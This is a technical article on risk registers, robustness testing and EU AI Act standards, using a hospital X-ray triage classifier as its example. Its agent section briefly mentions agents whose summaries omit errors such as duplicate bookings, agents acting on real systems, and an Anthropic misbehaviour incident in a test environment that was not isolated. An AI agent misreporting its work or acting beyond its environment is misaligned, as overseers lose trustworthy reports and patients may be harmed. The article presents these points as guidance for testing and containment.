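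The contributors also can't have separate shares that add up to 100%. Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the death. In Uber's simulation, a version of the software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. A register that credited each of these with saving one life would count three lives, although only one person died.

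The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs. But it addressed its recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety agency, Arizona and the association of state vehicle authorities, rather than directly to operators. These organizations could change how companies test self-driving cars.

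Weak safety management is the hardest contributor to enter in a register, because it did not happen at any one moment in the crash. The NTSB attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight to an inadequate safety culture. Saeri and colleagues could not classify "safety culture", one of 16 such measures, because it does not translate easily into a specific action. Uber could have split it into separate entries, such as weekly reviews of the operator videos and a safety manager with the authority to keep cars off the road. Each entry would have had an owner, and somebody could have checked whether the reviews took place.

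## Testing the entries in the risk register

Each entry in the hospital's register names a test, but most don't specify a passing result. Under entry C2, for example, the developer runs the same images on two computers, but the entry doesn't specify how many images to use or how much a score may change. A developer who doesn't set these figures before the test can decide afterwards that any result is good enough.

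Suppose the hospital wants to buy a third make of scanner, and the team enters "images from the new scanner differ from the training data" in the register. The developer has to turn that entry into a measurement with a limit.

### Six steps from an entry to a decision

AESIA sets out a six-step procedure in its guide to robustness. For the new scanner it might go like this:

1. Set the requirement and the metric. The developer chooses the detection rate, which is the share of collapsed lungs that the classifier finds, and allows it to drop by at most five percentage points.
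2. Plan the experiments. The developer will collect 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung from other hospitals that already use the new scanner.
3. Run the experiments and record the results, the data and the outputs.
4. Analyse the results. The classifier finds 94% of collapsed lungs on the known scanners and 88% on the new one, a drop of six points.
5. Interpret them alongside the other experiments. An earlier version of the classifier might have shown the same drop, for instance.
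6. Decide. If the system is not robust enough, the developer goes back to the step that can fix the problem, which may mean new data, a new metric or a new requirement.

The developer's test images include more faint cases than the hospital sees, so these rates can't be compared with the hospital's 95% target. The limit on the drop doesn't replace that target, because a classifier that found 60% of collapsed lungs on every scanner would show no drop.

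The procedure closely follows a workflow that ISO/IEC (2021) published in Part 1 of their 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted that part unchanged as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). ISO/IEC add that the second step should end with a written protocol covering the rationale, design, analysis and record-keeping, much like the plan for a clinical trial. They also warn against vague goals. For example, "robust to inputs dissimilar to those in training" is not testable, because the same network could meet that goal completely or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks.

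### Four properties, checked locally or globally

The detection rate measures performance across many patients. AESIA also describes properties that concern how the output responds when the input changes. Four of these also appear in the ISO/IEC series.

| Property | What the tester checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same | Rotate an X-ray by two degrees; the patient stays in the same queue |
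| Sensitivity | The output changes only within a limit | Add slight noise; the score moves by no more than 0.05 |
| Relevance | The right parts of the input determine the output | Cover the chest drain in an image; the score should hardly fall |
| Reachability | A series of actions reaches its goal and avoids forbidden states | An agent books follow-up scans and never cancels a patient's only appointment |

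The property names are less reliable than they appear in the table. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate, which is something different. AESIA defines stability and sensitivity in almost the same words. In Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC (2023) note that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output in response to an informative change in the input. This looks like a mistake, because the 2022 draft of the same note linked sensitivity to responding to such changes. A register entry should therefore specify the permitted change instead of relying on the property's name.

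Relevance is the hardest of the four to quantify. Software can highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected the score, but a person has to judge whether they were the right parts. ISO/IEC warn in their draft of Part 3 that these explanations can vary widely from one input to the next, and that generalising from them amplifies the assessor's bias.

A tester can check any of these properties locally or globally. A local check starts from one image and covers inputs close to it, such as every rotation of an X-ray by up to five degrees. A global check covers every valid input. ISO/IEC give aircraft collision avoidance as a case where global checks are practical, because each input has a meaning and a valid range that someone can state. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning, and nobody can specify which combinations of pixels make a valid chest X-ray.

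AESIA nevertheless wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both kinds, as far as the state of the art allows. It suggests running as many local checks as possible to compensate for their limits. This will turn up weak spots, but it can't guarantee that the system will work correctly for the next patient.

### The false-report example and other gaps in the guide

AESIA illustrates a local check with a system that helps Spanish police spot false crime reports. The worst mistake would be to label a genuine report false, because the police might then not deal with it properly. The tester selects equal numbers of genuine and false reports and uses a broad collection of Spanish words to produce new versions of each report with 5% of the words changed at random. The tester then studies how much the system's output varies between the original and new versions.

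The example is a reasonable start, but nobody could pass or fail this test because AESIA doesn't specify how many labels may change, how many reports to use, or how many versions of each.

Replacing words at random can also change a report's meaning. If one of the ten words replaced in a 200-word report is "not" or "knife", the report may describe a different event, and a different label could be correct. If the new words make no sense in context, the test shows how the system handles nonsense rather than the spelling mistakes, dialect and differences in how officers summarise that make real reports vary. A better test would use edits that two readers agree leave the meaning unchanged.

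The results also need to be separated by type of error. Suppose the edits change the classification of 1% of false reports to "genuine" and 7% of genuine reports to "false". With equal numbers of each, the average is 4%, which hides the higher rate of the more serious error, classifying a genuine report as false. The police could instead set a limit for that error alone, such as 1% of genuine reports.

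The guide is imprecise in other places too. Most of its robustness metrics are ordinary performance measures, such as the average size of an error, which indicate robustness only when a tester compares them before and after a change. For the police system, AESIA also describes a "formal" method. The provider builds a function from word counts that gives the right answer for a control group of reports, then compares the system's predictions with the function's. Formal methods normally prove something about a range of inputs, but this one only compares the system with a second, simpler model.

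The guide's reference to the future European standard on accuracy and robustness is also out of date. The guide names prEN 18229-2, but a Luxembourg fact sheet from Portail Qualité lists that part as covering transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5 of the European series, and work on that part began only on 4 August 2026, so providers will have to take their methods from the international series for some time.

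### Finding the perturbations

Part 3 of that series, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, deals with statistical testing and is much more specific than the Spanish guide. It was still a draft in September 2026. Voting closed on 28 April, and the wording may still change.

The draft describes two ways to find the perturbations to test. In the top-down approach, a developer starts from the intended domain and splits it into attributes. For the X-ray system, these include the patient's position, the patient's build and the scanner. Position can vary by tilt, and the scanner by contrast, noise and sharpness. ISO/IEC want the developer to describe how much each can vary and to justify the range. For example, the developer might test tilts of up to five degrees because repeat images of the same patient seldom differ by more.

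In the bottom-up approach, the developer starts from observed failures. Suppose radiologists report five missed lungs, and all five images show the leads of a heart monitor across the chest. Nobody had considered leads when dividing up the domain. The developer then adds leads as a perturbation and, under the draft, must set and justify a new threshold.

ISO/IEC require tests of each perturbation separately, where possible, and of meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because drops in performance do not simply add up. Suppose a tilt lowers the detection rate from 94% to 91%, and low contrast does the same. Each drop is within the five-point limit. If the classifier relies on contrast to find the edge of a tilted lung, the two together could lower the rate to 80%, rather than the 88% expected from adding the drops.

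Nobody can test every combination. Testing eight perturbations at three strengths each takes 24 tests, and testing all their pairs takes another 252 (28 pairs × 9 combinations of strengths). A sensible choice is to test the pairs that occur together for a reason. For example, X-rays of patients in bed are more often tilted, and they are more often low in contrast because the portable equipment is weaker.

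### Five families of statistical measures

The draft sorts its measures into five families:

- Performance drops. The tester measures performance under normal and changed conditions and subtracts. The comparison between scanners belongs here. It needs images with known diagnoses.
- Targeted tests. The tester makes one specific change and counts how often the output responds wrongly. ISO/IEC give examples for text, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a post, neither of which should alter the result. These tests often need no correct answers, since the tester only compares two outputs. The developer can rotate 10,000 X-rays that no doctor has labelled.
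- Separability. The tester estimates the smallest change that could flip a decision. The larger it is, the harder the model is to upset.
- Statistical reliability engineering. The tester does not choose the harmful change in advance but estimates how likely one is within some range.
- Curvature. The tester measures how sharply the model's output bends as the input varies. The reasoning is that a simpler output surface goes with a more robust model.

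Only three of these families can support a pass or fail verdict. ISO/IEC recommend separability and curvature only for comparing models. If a developer reports that the smallest harmful change is 0.03, the hospital can't tell whether that is good, but it can prefer a model that scores 0.05 on the same test.

Methods from reliability engineering can estimate how often failures occur when they are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Suppose one random noise pattern in a million pushes a sick patient's score below 0.5. A tester would have to try millions of patterns to see a few. In multilevel splitting, the tester first looks for patterns that push the score below 0.8 and finds that one in 100 does. The tester then makes variations of those patterns and finds that one in 100 pushes the score below 0.65. Repeating the step from those, the tester finds that one in 100 pushes it below 0.5.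 Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the process takes thousands of trials instead of millions.

The draft's advice on entropy needs more caution. Entropy measures how undecided a model is. A score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, while a score of 0.02 has only 0.14 bits. ISO/IEC suggest that low entropy across predictions points to higher robustness. But a model can be confidently wrong about an image unlike anything in its training data, so a developer who selects for low entropy might choose the most overconfident classifier.

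The draft also links the first two families to the top-down approach and the other three to the bottom-up one. This link is hard to follow, since none of those three starts from failures in the field. A hospital that learns about the heart-monitor leads would do better to run a targeted test, in which it adds leads to ordinary images and counts how many patients change queue.

### Proof instead of sampling

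Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a range. In the process it describes, the developer writes an exact mathematical model of the network, states the requirement in the same form, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

One robustness test checks whether a network would change its answer if somebody altered any one pixel of an image. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels with 256 shades of grey allows about 67 million such alterations, and a fast computer could try them all. Altering any two pixels allows more than 2,000 trillion combinations, which only a proof can cover.

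Some results are inconclusive because exact methods are slow on large networks and faster ones approximate. One fast method tracks only the range of values that each number inside the network can take. Suppose a number *x* lies between 0 and 1, and a later step subtracts *x* from itself. The result is always 0, but the method doesn't record that both numbers are the same *x*, so it concludes only that the result lies between −1 and 1. It therefore can't prove that the result is below 0.5, although this is true. According to AESIA, the roughest approximations can handle millions of neurons per second, but the precise ones do not scale to large networks.

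A proof also covers only the stated property. A developer may prove that no brightness change of up to 2% alters the classifier's answer for a certain X-ray, but this doesn't show that the answer is correct. Some proofs ignore rounding by assuming exact arithmetic, so they may not hold after the developer compresses the classifier for a cheaper computer (entry C2).

A developer also has to be able to express the perturbation as a formula. This is easy for a rotation or a change in brightness but hard for "images from a different make of scanner", so the developer has to rely on sampling for that entry.

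### When 400 cases cannot settle the question

The measured drop on the new scanner was six points, which suggests that the classifier failed the five-point limit, but another 400 patients would have given a slightly different detection rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the detection rate on the new scanner is 88% plus or minus 3.2 points.

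If the 94% for the known scanners is exact, the true drop is plausibly between 2.8 and 9.2 points. That range includes the five-point limit, so we can't tell from this test whether the classifier meets it. If the 94% also comes from only 400 cases, the range widens to between 2.1 and 9.9 points.

The ISO/IEC standards treat this uncertainty differently. Part 1 calls for an appropriate statistical test to reach the decision. The draft of Part 3 requires developers to set the threshold before the assessment, which improves on the Spanish guide. For performance drops, however, the draft counts a system as robust if the *measured* drop is below the threshold. Under that rule the classifier fails, but a classifier whose true drop was seven points would pass about one time in ten by luck.

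A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below the limit. The classifier would then have to find at least 367 of the 400 cases, a measured drop of at most 2.25 points. The developer could have calculated this during planning and seen that 400 cases were enough to pass a very good classifier but not one near the limit.

To shrink the margin from 3.2 points to 1, the developer needs about 4,060 X-rays with collapsed lungs, ten times as many. Even then, if the true drop is six points, the interval will exclude a five-point drop only about half the time. The hospital sees 1,000 collapsed lungs a year across all its scanners, so the developer would have to pool images from many hospitals.

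An easier option is to test the classifier on two versions of the same images. ISO/IEC distinguish between separate sets of normal and abnormal data and "minimal pairs", which differ only in the condition under test. The hospital can't X-ray every patient twice for a test, but the developer could process 400 existing images to look as if they came from the new scanner. Suppose the classifier finds 376 of the 400 cases in the original images, but in the processed versions it misses 28 of those and finds four it had missed before. The drop is again 24 cases, or six points, but the margin of error is 2.7 points instead of 3.9, because differences between patients no longer affect the comparison. That still leaves a range of 3.3 to 8.7 points. The developer also has to show that the processed images closely resemble those from the new scanner, or the result won't apply to that scanner.

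### No failures in 3,000 trials

A system can pass every trial in a test and still fail later. If it fails in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the developer rotates 3,000 X-rays by two degrees and no patient changes queue, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 20,000 images a year, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 20 wrong changes. With one failure in the 3,000, the upper bound would be about 0.16%.

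The rule holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. If the developer makes 100 rotated versions of each of 30 X-rays, the 3,000 images may amount to little more than 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure put the bound near 10%. X-rays of 3,000 standing patients provide no evidence about patients X-rayed in bed.

Ordinary software needs fewer test images. If the formatting code reads the greyscale label correctly on one image from a scanner, it will do so on the next image with the same label, so the tester needs only one image for each kind of label.

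### Tests for components, connections and safeguards

Testing a component entry usually requires only one part of the system and a good dataset. For the chest drains (C1), the developer measures the detection rate separately for images without drains. For the compressed classifier (C2), the draft of Part 3 recommends checking whether the earlier thresholds still hold after a change of arithmetic, including a change in the order in which numbers are added. The developer can run 10,000 unlabelled images on both computers and set a limit of 0.02 on the difference in any score.

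A system may also need to meet a minimum speed. AESIA describes a system that ranks employees for promotion and that customers install on their own computers. The provider measures the time per evaluation and the number of evaluations per second, because an employee whose score arrives late could lose a place in the ranking. It also tells customers what hardware they need.

Testing entries about connections and safeguards requires fault injection, which means creating a fault on purpose and checking whether the rest of the system handles it. For the silent stop (I3), a tester switches off the classifier in a copy of the system and records what the worklist displays and who gets a message. The tester then switches the classifier back on and checks that the waiting images receive scores. For the inverted images (I1), the tester changes the greyscale label in a file. Other faults worth injecting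 between two parts are a delayed message, a duplicate, a missing field and an old software version.

Fault injection lets a hospital test a safeguard without waiting years for evidence. In normal use, the monitor that checks for the classifier's mistakes has about four chances a year to catch one. A tester can send it 300 artificially damaged images in an afternoon, and if it catches all of them, its miss rate for that kind of damage is below about 1%. The tester also has to send it normal images and count the false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything would also catch every damaged image.

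The weak point of fault injection is the choice of faults. If the people who built the monitor also design the tests, they will probably inject the faults they had in mind when they built it. Faults copied from real incidents provide better evidence. Fault injection also doesn't show how often a fault occurs. It shows what happens when the classifier stops, but the hospital needs its own records to know that this happens four times a year.

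ISO/IEC accept that a developer can achieve robustness by handing control to an operator, in which case the test can focus on whether the system detects the unusual condition. The hospital's safeguard also depends on somebody responding. An end-to-end trial tests both detection and response. A radiographer sends a known X-ray of a collapsed lung, under an invented patient's name, from the scanner to the worklist, and the hospital measures the time until a radiologist opens it.

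Such trials take staff time, so the hospital will run few of them. Suppose it switches off the classifier once a month for a year, without warning, and somebody responds in time on all twelve occasions. The true failure rate of the alarm and its recipients could still be as high as 22%. Twelve drills can reveal a fault such as an alarm sent to a phone left in a drawer, but they are too few to support a claim of 99% reliability.

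| Entry | Test | Limit set in advance | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: Chest drains | Detection rate on images without drains | At least 95% | Few untreated cases |
| C2: Lower precision | Same images on both computers | No score moves by more than 0.02 | Rare images may be missing |
| I1: Inverted images | One known image from every scanner, through to the worklist | No failures | A later scanner or update needs a new test |
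| I2: Changed language model | Same 1,000 notes before and after the change | At most 3% extra images in the urgent queue | Old notes may not resemble new ones |
| I3 and M3: Silent stop, dead alarm | Unannounced stop of the classifier | A response within 15 minutes, every time | Few drills |
| M1 and M2: Contrast check, monitor | Damaged images, then normal ones | At least 95% caught, at most 1% false alarms | Artificial damage may differ from real damage |

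The limit for I2 is the spare capacity that the classifier leaves in the urgent queue. If the new version adds 6%, a sample of 1,000 notes gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the result is clearly over the limit. The sample size needed depends mostly on how far the result is from the limit.

No published standard deals in much detail with how AI components interact with other software. ISO/IEC have been drafting a specification on verifying and validating AI systems, DTS 42119-3, that covers these interactions, but they sent the draft back to its committee in October 2025.

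Test results also go out of date. The draft of Part 3 requires operators to collect representative data regularly and apply the original thresholds again, more often where the risk is higher. If a system keeps learning, ISO/IEC require tests on both old and new data, because a classifier that adapts to a new scanner may get worse on images from older ones. AESIA recommends canary deployment for new versions, which means releasing them to a small group of users first while the provider watches for problems.

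### What changes for language models

A tester can compare two scores from the X-ray classifier, but two discharge letters drafted by a language model can differ in every sentence and both be correct. Somebody has to judge whether the meaning changed, and that judgement has an error rate. If an automatic check for matching meaning wrongly passes 4% of rewordings and the measured failure rate is 5%, most of those failures could be errors in the test. The tester should read the failed cases before reporting a rate that low.

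Treating every answer as independent also overstates the evidence. Suppose a tester writes each of 100 referral notes in five wordings and runs each wording five times. This gives 2,500 answers, but the 25 answers to each note tend to be right or wrong together. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per note and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 2,500 answers are equivalent to about 192 independent ones. For a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is then 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.2. A tester with a fixed budget should add notes first, then wordings, then repeats, since Faghih and colleagues found that rewording usually changed answers more often than repetition did.

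The limit also has to state how many attempts must succeed. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 would pass a 95% limit on a single try but fail it if they had to answer every variant correctly every time.

Formal methods are mostly unavailable to a hospital that rents its model. The more precise ones need the network's internal parameters, which the supplier keeps secret. AESIA mentions methods that require only submitting inputs and observing outputs, but they are less accurate.

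### What changes for agents

An agent that arranges follow-up scans takes a series of actions, each of which changes what it sees next. The relevant property is reachability, meaning whether the agent can get into a forbidden state. ISO/IEC recommend statistical methods only when the range of possible outputs is small and the tester can run enough sequences to cover it, because a test may miss the few sequences that lead to a forbidden state. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

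The restrictions around an agent are often easier to test than the agent itself. If the booking system refuses to let the agent cancel a patient's only appointment, a tester can send that request directly, in every form the system accepts, without waiting for the agent to try it. IMDA distinguishes between what an agent can do and how freely it decides, and the first is much easier to check because ordinary software controls it.

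Fault injection suits agents because many of their failures start with a tool that malfunctions. The tester can let the booking system accept an appointment and then report a timeout. An agent that doesn't check whether the first booking succeeded will try again and book the patient twice. The tester can also supply the record of a different patient with the same name, or put an out-of-date policy among the documents the agent consults. The tester should judge the outcome from the booking system's records, because the agent's summary may leave out the duplicate.

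Sometimes the agent should change its behaviour and doesn't. When Anthropic reran its most serious incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model's behaviour changed little. A stability test would have counted that as a success, so the register has to record, for each perturbation, whether the agent should continue or stop.

Testers should also check the test environment, as the open internet connection in Anthropic's original tests showed. A classifier under test can only produce a wrong score, but an agent can send real messages or cancel real appointments. Before each run, the tester should use an ordinary program to try to reach the outside world from inside the environment, and start the agent only if every attempt fails.

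## Accepting the remaining risk and assessing conformity

The developer has retrained the classifier so that it relies less on chest drains (entry C1). It now finds 96.5% of untreated collapsed lungs in a test on 1,000 X-rays of them, pooled from several hospitals to match this hospital's mix of patients. At that rate it will miss about 7 of the hospital's 200 untreated patients a year, and one in five of those missed, or about 1.4 a year, will come to harm. Somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

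### Who sets the limit

Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges, or by what measure.

The draft standard prEN 18228 leaves the provider to set the criteria for accepting risk. Its scope, as shown in the iTeh Standards sample, requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. The provider needs criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall risk, and a management policy for setting them. One annex covers the evidence behind the criteria, and another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

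The overall criterion matters because small risks add up. Suppose the developer accepts at most 1.5 harmed patients a year from any one entry and at most 2 from all entries combined, which matches the hospital's limit of 10 missed patients. The retrained classifier (C1) leaves 1.4, the cheaper computer (C2) up to 1.2 and the silent stop (I3) 0.2. Each entry is within its limit, but the total of up to 2.8 can exceed the overall limit. If the developer keeps the classifier at full precision, C2 disappears and the total falls to 1.6. The developer also has to check for double counting. If it tested C1 on the compressed classifier, the 1.4 already includes the effect of C2.

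The case for leaving the level of acceptable risk open is that the draft covers every kind of high-risk system, and a committee setting a number for each would probably never finish. A fixed number would also go out of date, whereas providers are expected under the draft to take account of the state of the art. ISO 14971 likewise leaves the level to medical device makers.

The argument against this approach is that the company selling the product decides how much harm is acceptable, while patients bear it. Two competitors could follow the same standard with limits of 2 and 20 harmed patients a year. A provider can also choose a baseline that makes its product look good. With no triage system, all 200 untreated patients might wait as long as those in the routine queue do now, and 40 would come to harm. Even the old classifier, with 16 harmed patients a year, looks very successful compared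 with that baseline, but it looks unacceptable compared with a rival product that harms one.

I don't expect a general standard to contain the numerical criteria, but it could make them harder to manipulate. The developer should record and date its criteria before testing, state what comparison they are based on, and show them to the hospital. Standards for particular products could then set minimum levels.

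### A completed row, and why multiplying scores misleads

| Field | Entry C1: Chest drains |
|---|---|
| Contributor | Training data contain too few untreated collapsed lungs |
| Route to harm | Classifier relies on drains; untreated patients go to the routine queue |
| Risk before mitigation | 80 missed, about 16 harmed a year |
| Mitigation | Retrain on more X-rays of untreated patients |
| Limit set before the test | At least 95% found, with the whole margin of error above 95% |
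| Result | 96.5%, plus or minus 1.1 points |
| Residual risk | 7 missed, about 1.4 harmed a year |
| Criterion for one entry | At most 1.5 harmed a year |
| Decision | Accept until the next retraining or change of scanner |
| Owner | Developer's data team |

Many registers replace these figures with two ratings from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for severity, and multiply them. Suppose a likelihood of 5 means more than 10 harmed patients a year, 4 means 1 to 10, and 3 means 0.1 to 1. If the team rates delayed treatment 3 for severity, C1 scores 5 × 3 = 15 before retraining and 4 × 3 = 12 afterwards. The score falls by a fifth even though the number of harmed patients falls by more than 90%. The score would also be 12 if retraining had left 9 harmed patients a year.

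The ratings are ordinal, so they show which level is higher but not by how much. Each step in likelihood here means about ten times as many patients, but when the ratings are multiplied, a 5 counts as only a quarter more than a 4.

Multiplying the scores also introduces an implicit value judgement. A fault that kills one patient every five years would score 3 × 5 = 15, the same as C1 before retraining. The register would then rank one death in five years as equal to 80 delayed and harmed patients, although nobody decided that the two were equivalent.

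Ratings are still useful where there is no frequency to estimate, as with planted images (C3). The team can decide in advance what each of the 25 combinations of likelihood and severity requires. For C3, the rule might be that nobody releases a retrained classifier until screening has caught at least 90% of the false labels that testers planted in a copy of the data.

### What an assessor looks for

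Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most systems in sensitive fields such as hiring carry it out themselves. Manufacturers of medical devices follow the procedure in the device rules, which usually involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to examine products.

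In either case, an assurance case makes the register easier to judge. It consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the X-ray system:

- Claim: on the approved scanners, the system sends at least 95% of untreated collapsed lungs to the urgent queue.
- Argument: the developer has identified the contributors that could lower this rate, has controlled each one, and has checked that the remaining misses together stay within the limit.
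- Evidence: the test on 1,000 images, the runs from scanner to worklist, the drills with the classifier switched off, and the hospital's records.

The argument is usually the weakest part. If the developer tested the full-precision classifier and then installed the compressed one, every test result could be accurate and the claim still false. A good assessor therefore looks for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is correct. The developer should do this first, because people who build a case for their own product tend to collect evidence in its favour.

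Traceability lets the assessor follow each contributor to its mitigation, test and result, and back again. The assessor can find contributors that nobody tested by tracing forward, and results that no longer apply by tracing back. If the C1 test used version 4.2 of the classifier and the hospital runs version 4.3, someone has to show that the change doesn't matter or repeat the test. The record of each result therefore needs to include the versions of the classifier, the formatting code and the test data.

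No developer can test every combination of conditions, so the assessor needs to know how many patients the untested combinations affect. Suppose the tests cover combinations that account for 88% of untreated patients. The other 12% are 24 patients a year, perhaps those X-rayed in bed on the new mobile scanner. If the classifier missed half of them, those 12 patients alone would exceed the hospital's limit. The assessor learns more from a list of untested combinations, with the number of patients in each, than from a statement that testing was "comprehensive".

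After release, the developer has to check whether its estimates were right. The draft prEN 18228 has separate clauses on collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. The hospital's limit of 10 missed patients a year averages 2.5 per quarter. If the true rate were at that limit, six or more misses would occur in a quarter only about 4% of the time, so six known misses would be a sensible trigger for reopening C1. The count depends on the hospital finding and reporting its misses, so the contract should require the hospital to do both.

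Some changes require a new conformity assessment. The Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment, much as the FDA does with its change control plans.

### Twenty questions on Article 15(4)

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, published in November 2026, offers a way to collect this evidence. Researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and an annex of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Twenty of these concern Article 15(4), the robustness duty.

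| What the questions cover | Possible evidence for a hiring tool | What an assessor should still check |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of failure tested, and how staff detect them in use | Reports of tests with crashes and network outages | Whether the tests include wrong scores as well as stops |
| Targets for time between failures and time to repair, and who is accountable | Service records and a named manager | Whether applicants lose their chance during a repair |
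| Errors in outside systems that the tool depends on | Version control, a fallback, and monitoring for unusual output | Whether the fallback uses the same supplier's model |
| Backups, and whether they can be restored | Results of a trial restoration | Whether the backup can handle a busy day |
| Feedback loops in tools that keep learning | Checks on the data that go into retraining | Whether anyone learns how rejected applicants would have performed |

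The questions are good for finding faults that have no owner or plan. For nearly every kind of fault, they cover whether the provider has tested for it, how staff would notice it and what they would do next. They also mark redundancy as optional, so a team does not treat a backup as a legal duty in every case.

They are weaker on quiet failures. Suppose a hiring tool runs for 495 hours between failures and takes 5 hours to repair. It is available 99% of the time, but this figure doesn't reflect a parser that drops the second page of every CV. Only one of the twenty questions clearly concerns two problems at once. It asks whether backup resources could handle peak load if the main path failed. Another question in the toolkit asks for a numerical robustness threshold and a justification, but the provider has to supply both. The toolkit's developers have left an empirical evaluation for later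 work, so there is no evidence yet that the toolkit makes systems more robust.

Providers that rent a language model may be unable to answer some conformity assessment questions. The EU AI Act requires the model's developer to give them only the high-level documentation in Annex XII. The fuller documentation in Annex XI, including the reasons for the main design choices, goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A regulator may therefore know more about the model than the provider that has to prove the finished system's conformity. Article 25(4) requires written agreements to close such gaps, but a small provider may have little power to negotiate one. The provider can at least run its own regression tests, comparing outputs before and after each change to the model.

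### How a standard acquires legal force

A classification in a standard binds nobody when a committee first writes it down. In the EU it gains legal weight in five steps:

1. Request. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on named subjects. For the AI Act, the European Commission lists ten, including risk management, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.
2. Drafting. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes the text. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't draft.
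3. Public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it.
4. Publication. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, normally after a second, formal vote.
5. Citation. The Commission checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

After the fifth step, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the product's conformity has to disprove it. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to show for itself that it meets the Act.

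The presumption covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses, and an annex to each cited standard lists them. For prEN 18228, the presumption would probably protect the developer's process for setting criteria more than it would protect the developer's limit of 2 harmed patients, because the standard doesn't set a limit. An authority could still argue that the developer chose a bad limit.

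Work on the standards is years behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, in which case comments from the enquiry would not be addressed until the next version.

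This saves months, but a known defect could reach the first published version. If a hospital association pointed out during the enquiry that a clause made no sense for triage, providers might still follow that clause for years. CEN-CENELEC call the measure exceptional and note that the enquiry remains open to all stakeholders. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that concern about openness persists.

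| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026; cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |
| EN 18229, Part 5 | Robustness | Project registered in August 2026 |

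EN 18286 was the first standard for the Act to complete all five steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records the citation. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, such as who approves a release and who keeps the records. A developer that follows it gains no presumption that its classifier is robust, because Article 15 is a separate requirement.

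### The missing robustness standard

The Spanish guide's outdated reference to prEN 18229-2 is understandable because the records on robustness contradict each other. In May 2025, DIN registered Part 2 of the EN 18229 series as covering accuracy and robustness. A later DIN record keeps that title, but its summary describes a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026) lists separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, but none for robustness. DIN has since registered robustness as Part 5.

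The most likely explanation is that the committee split up the series and some databases kept the old title. The draft prEN 18228 supports this, since it still refers to Part 1 by the combined title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Anyone citing prEN 18229-2 as the robustness standard should therefore check the draft text first.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties partly because the standards were late.

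Part 5 may still miss the first date. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, a robustness draft would have to enter enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready for hiring tools. If it is late, providers will have to justify their own methods. Providers have good reason to start collecting data before the standard is ready, because a test that needs 1,000 X-rays of untreated patients can take longer to prepare than a document.

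### Voluntary assurance

A company that wants a certificate now can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The standard covers an organisation's policies and procedures. An auditor might check that the X-ray developer has a process for assessing risks, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. A certificate doesn't show that a particular version of the classifier finds 95% of collapsed lungs.

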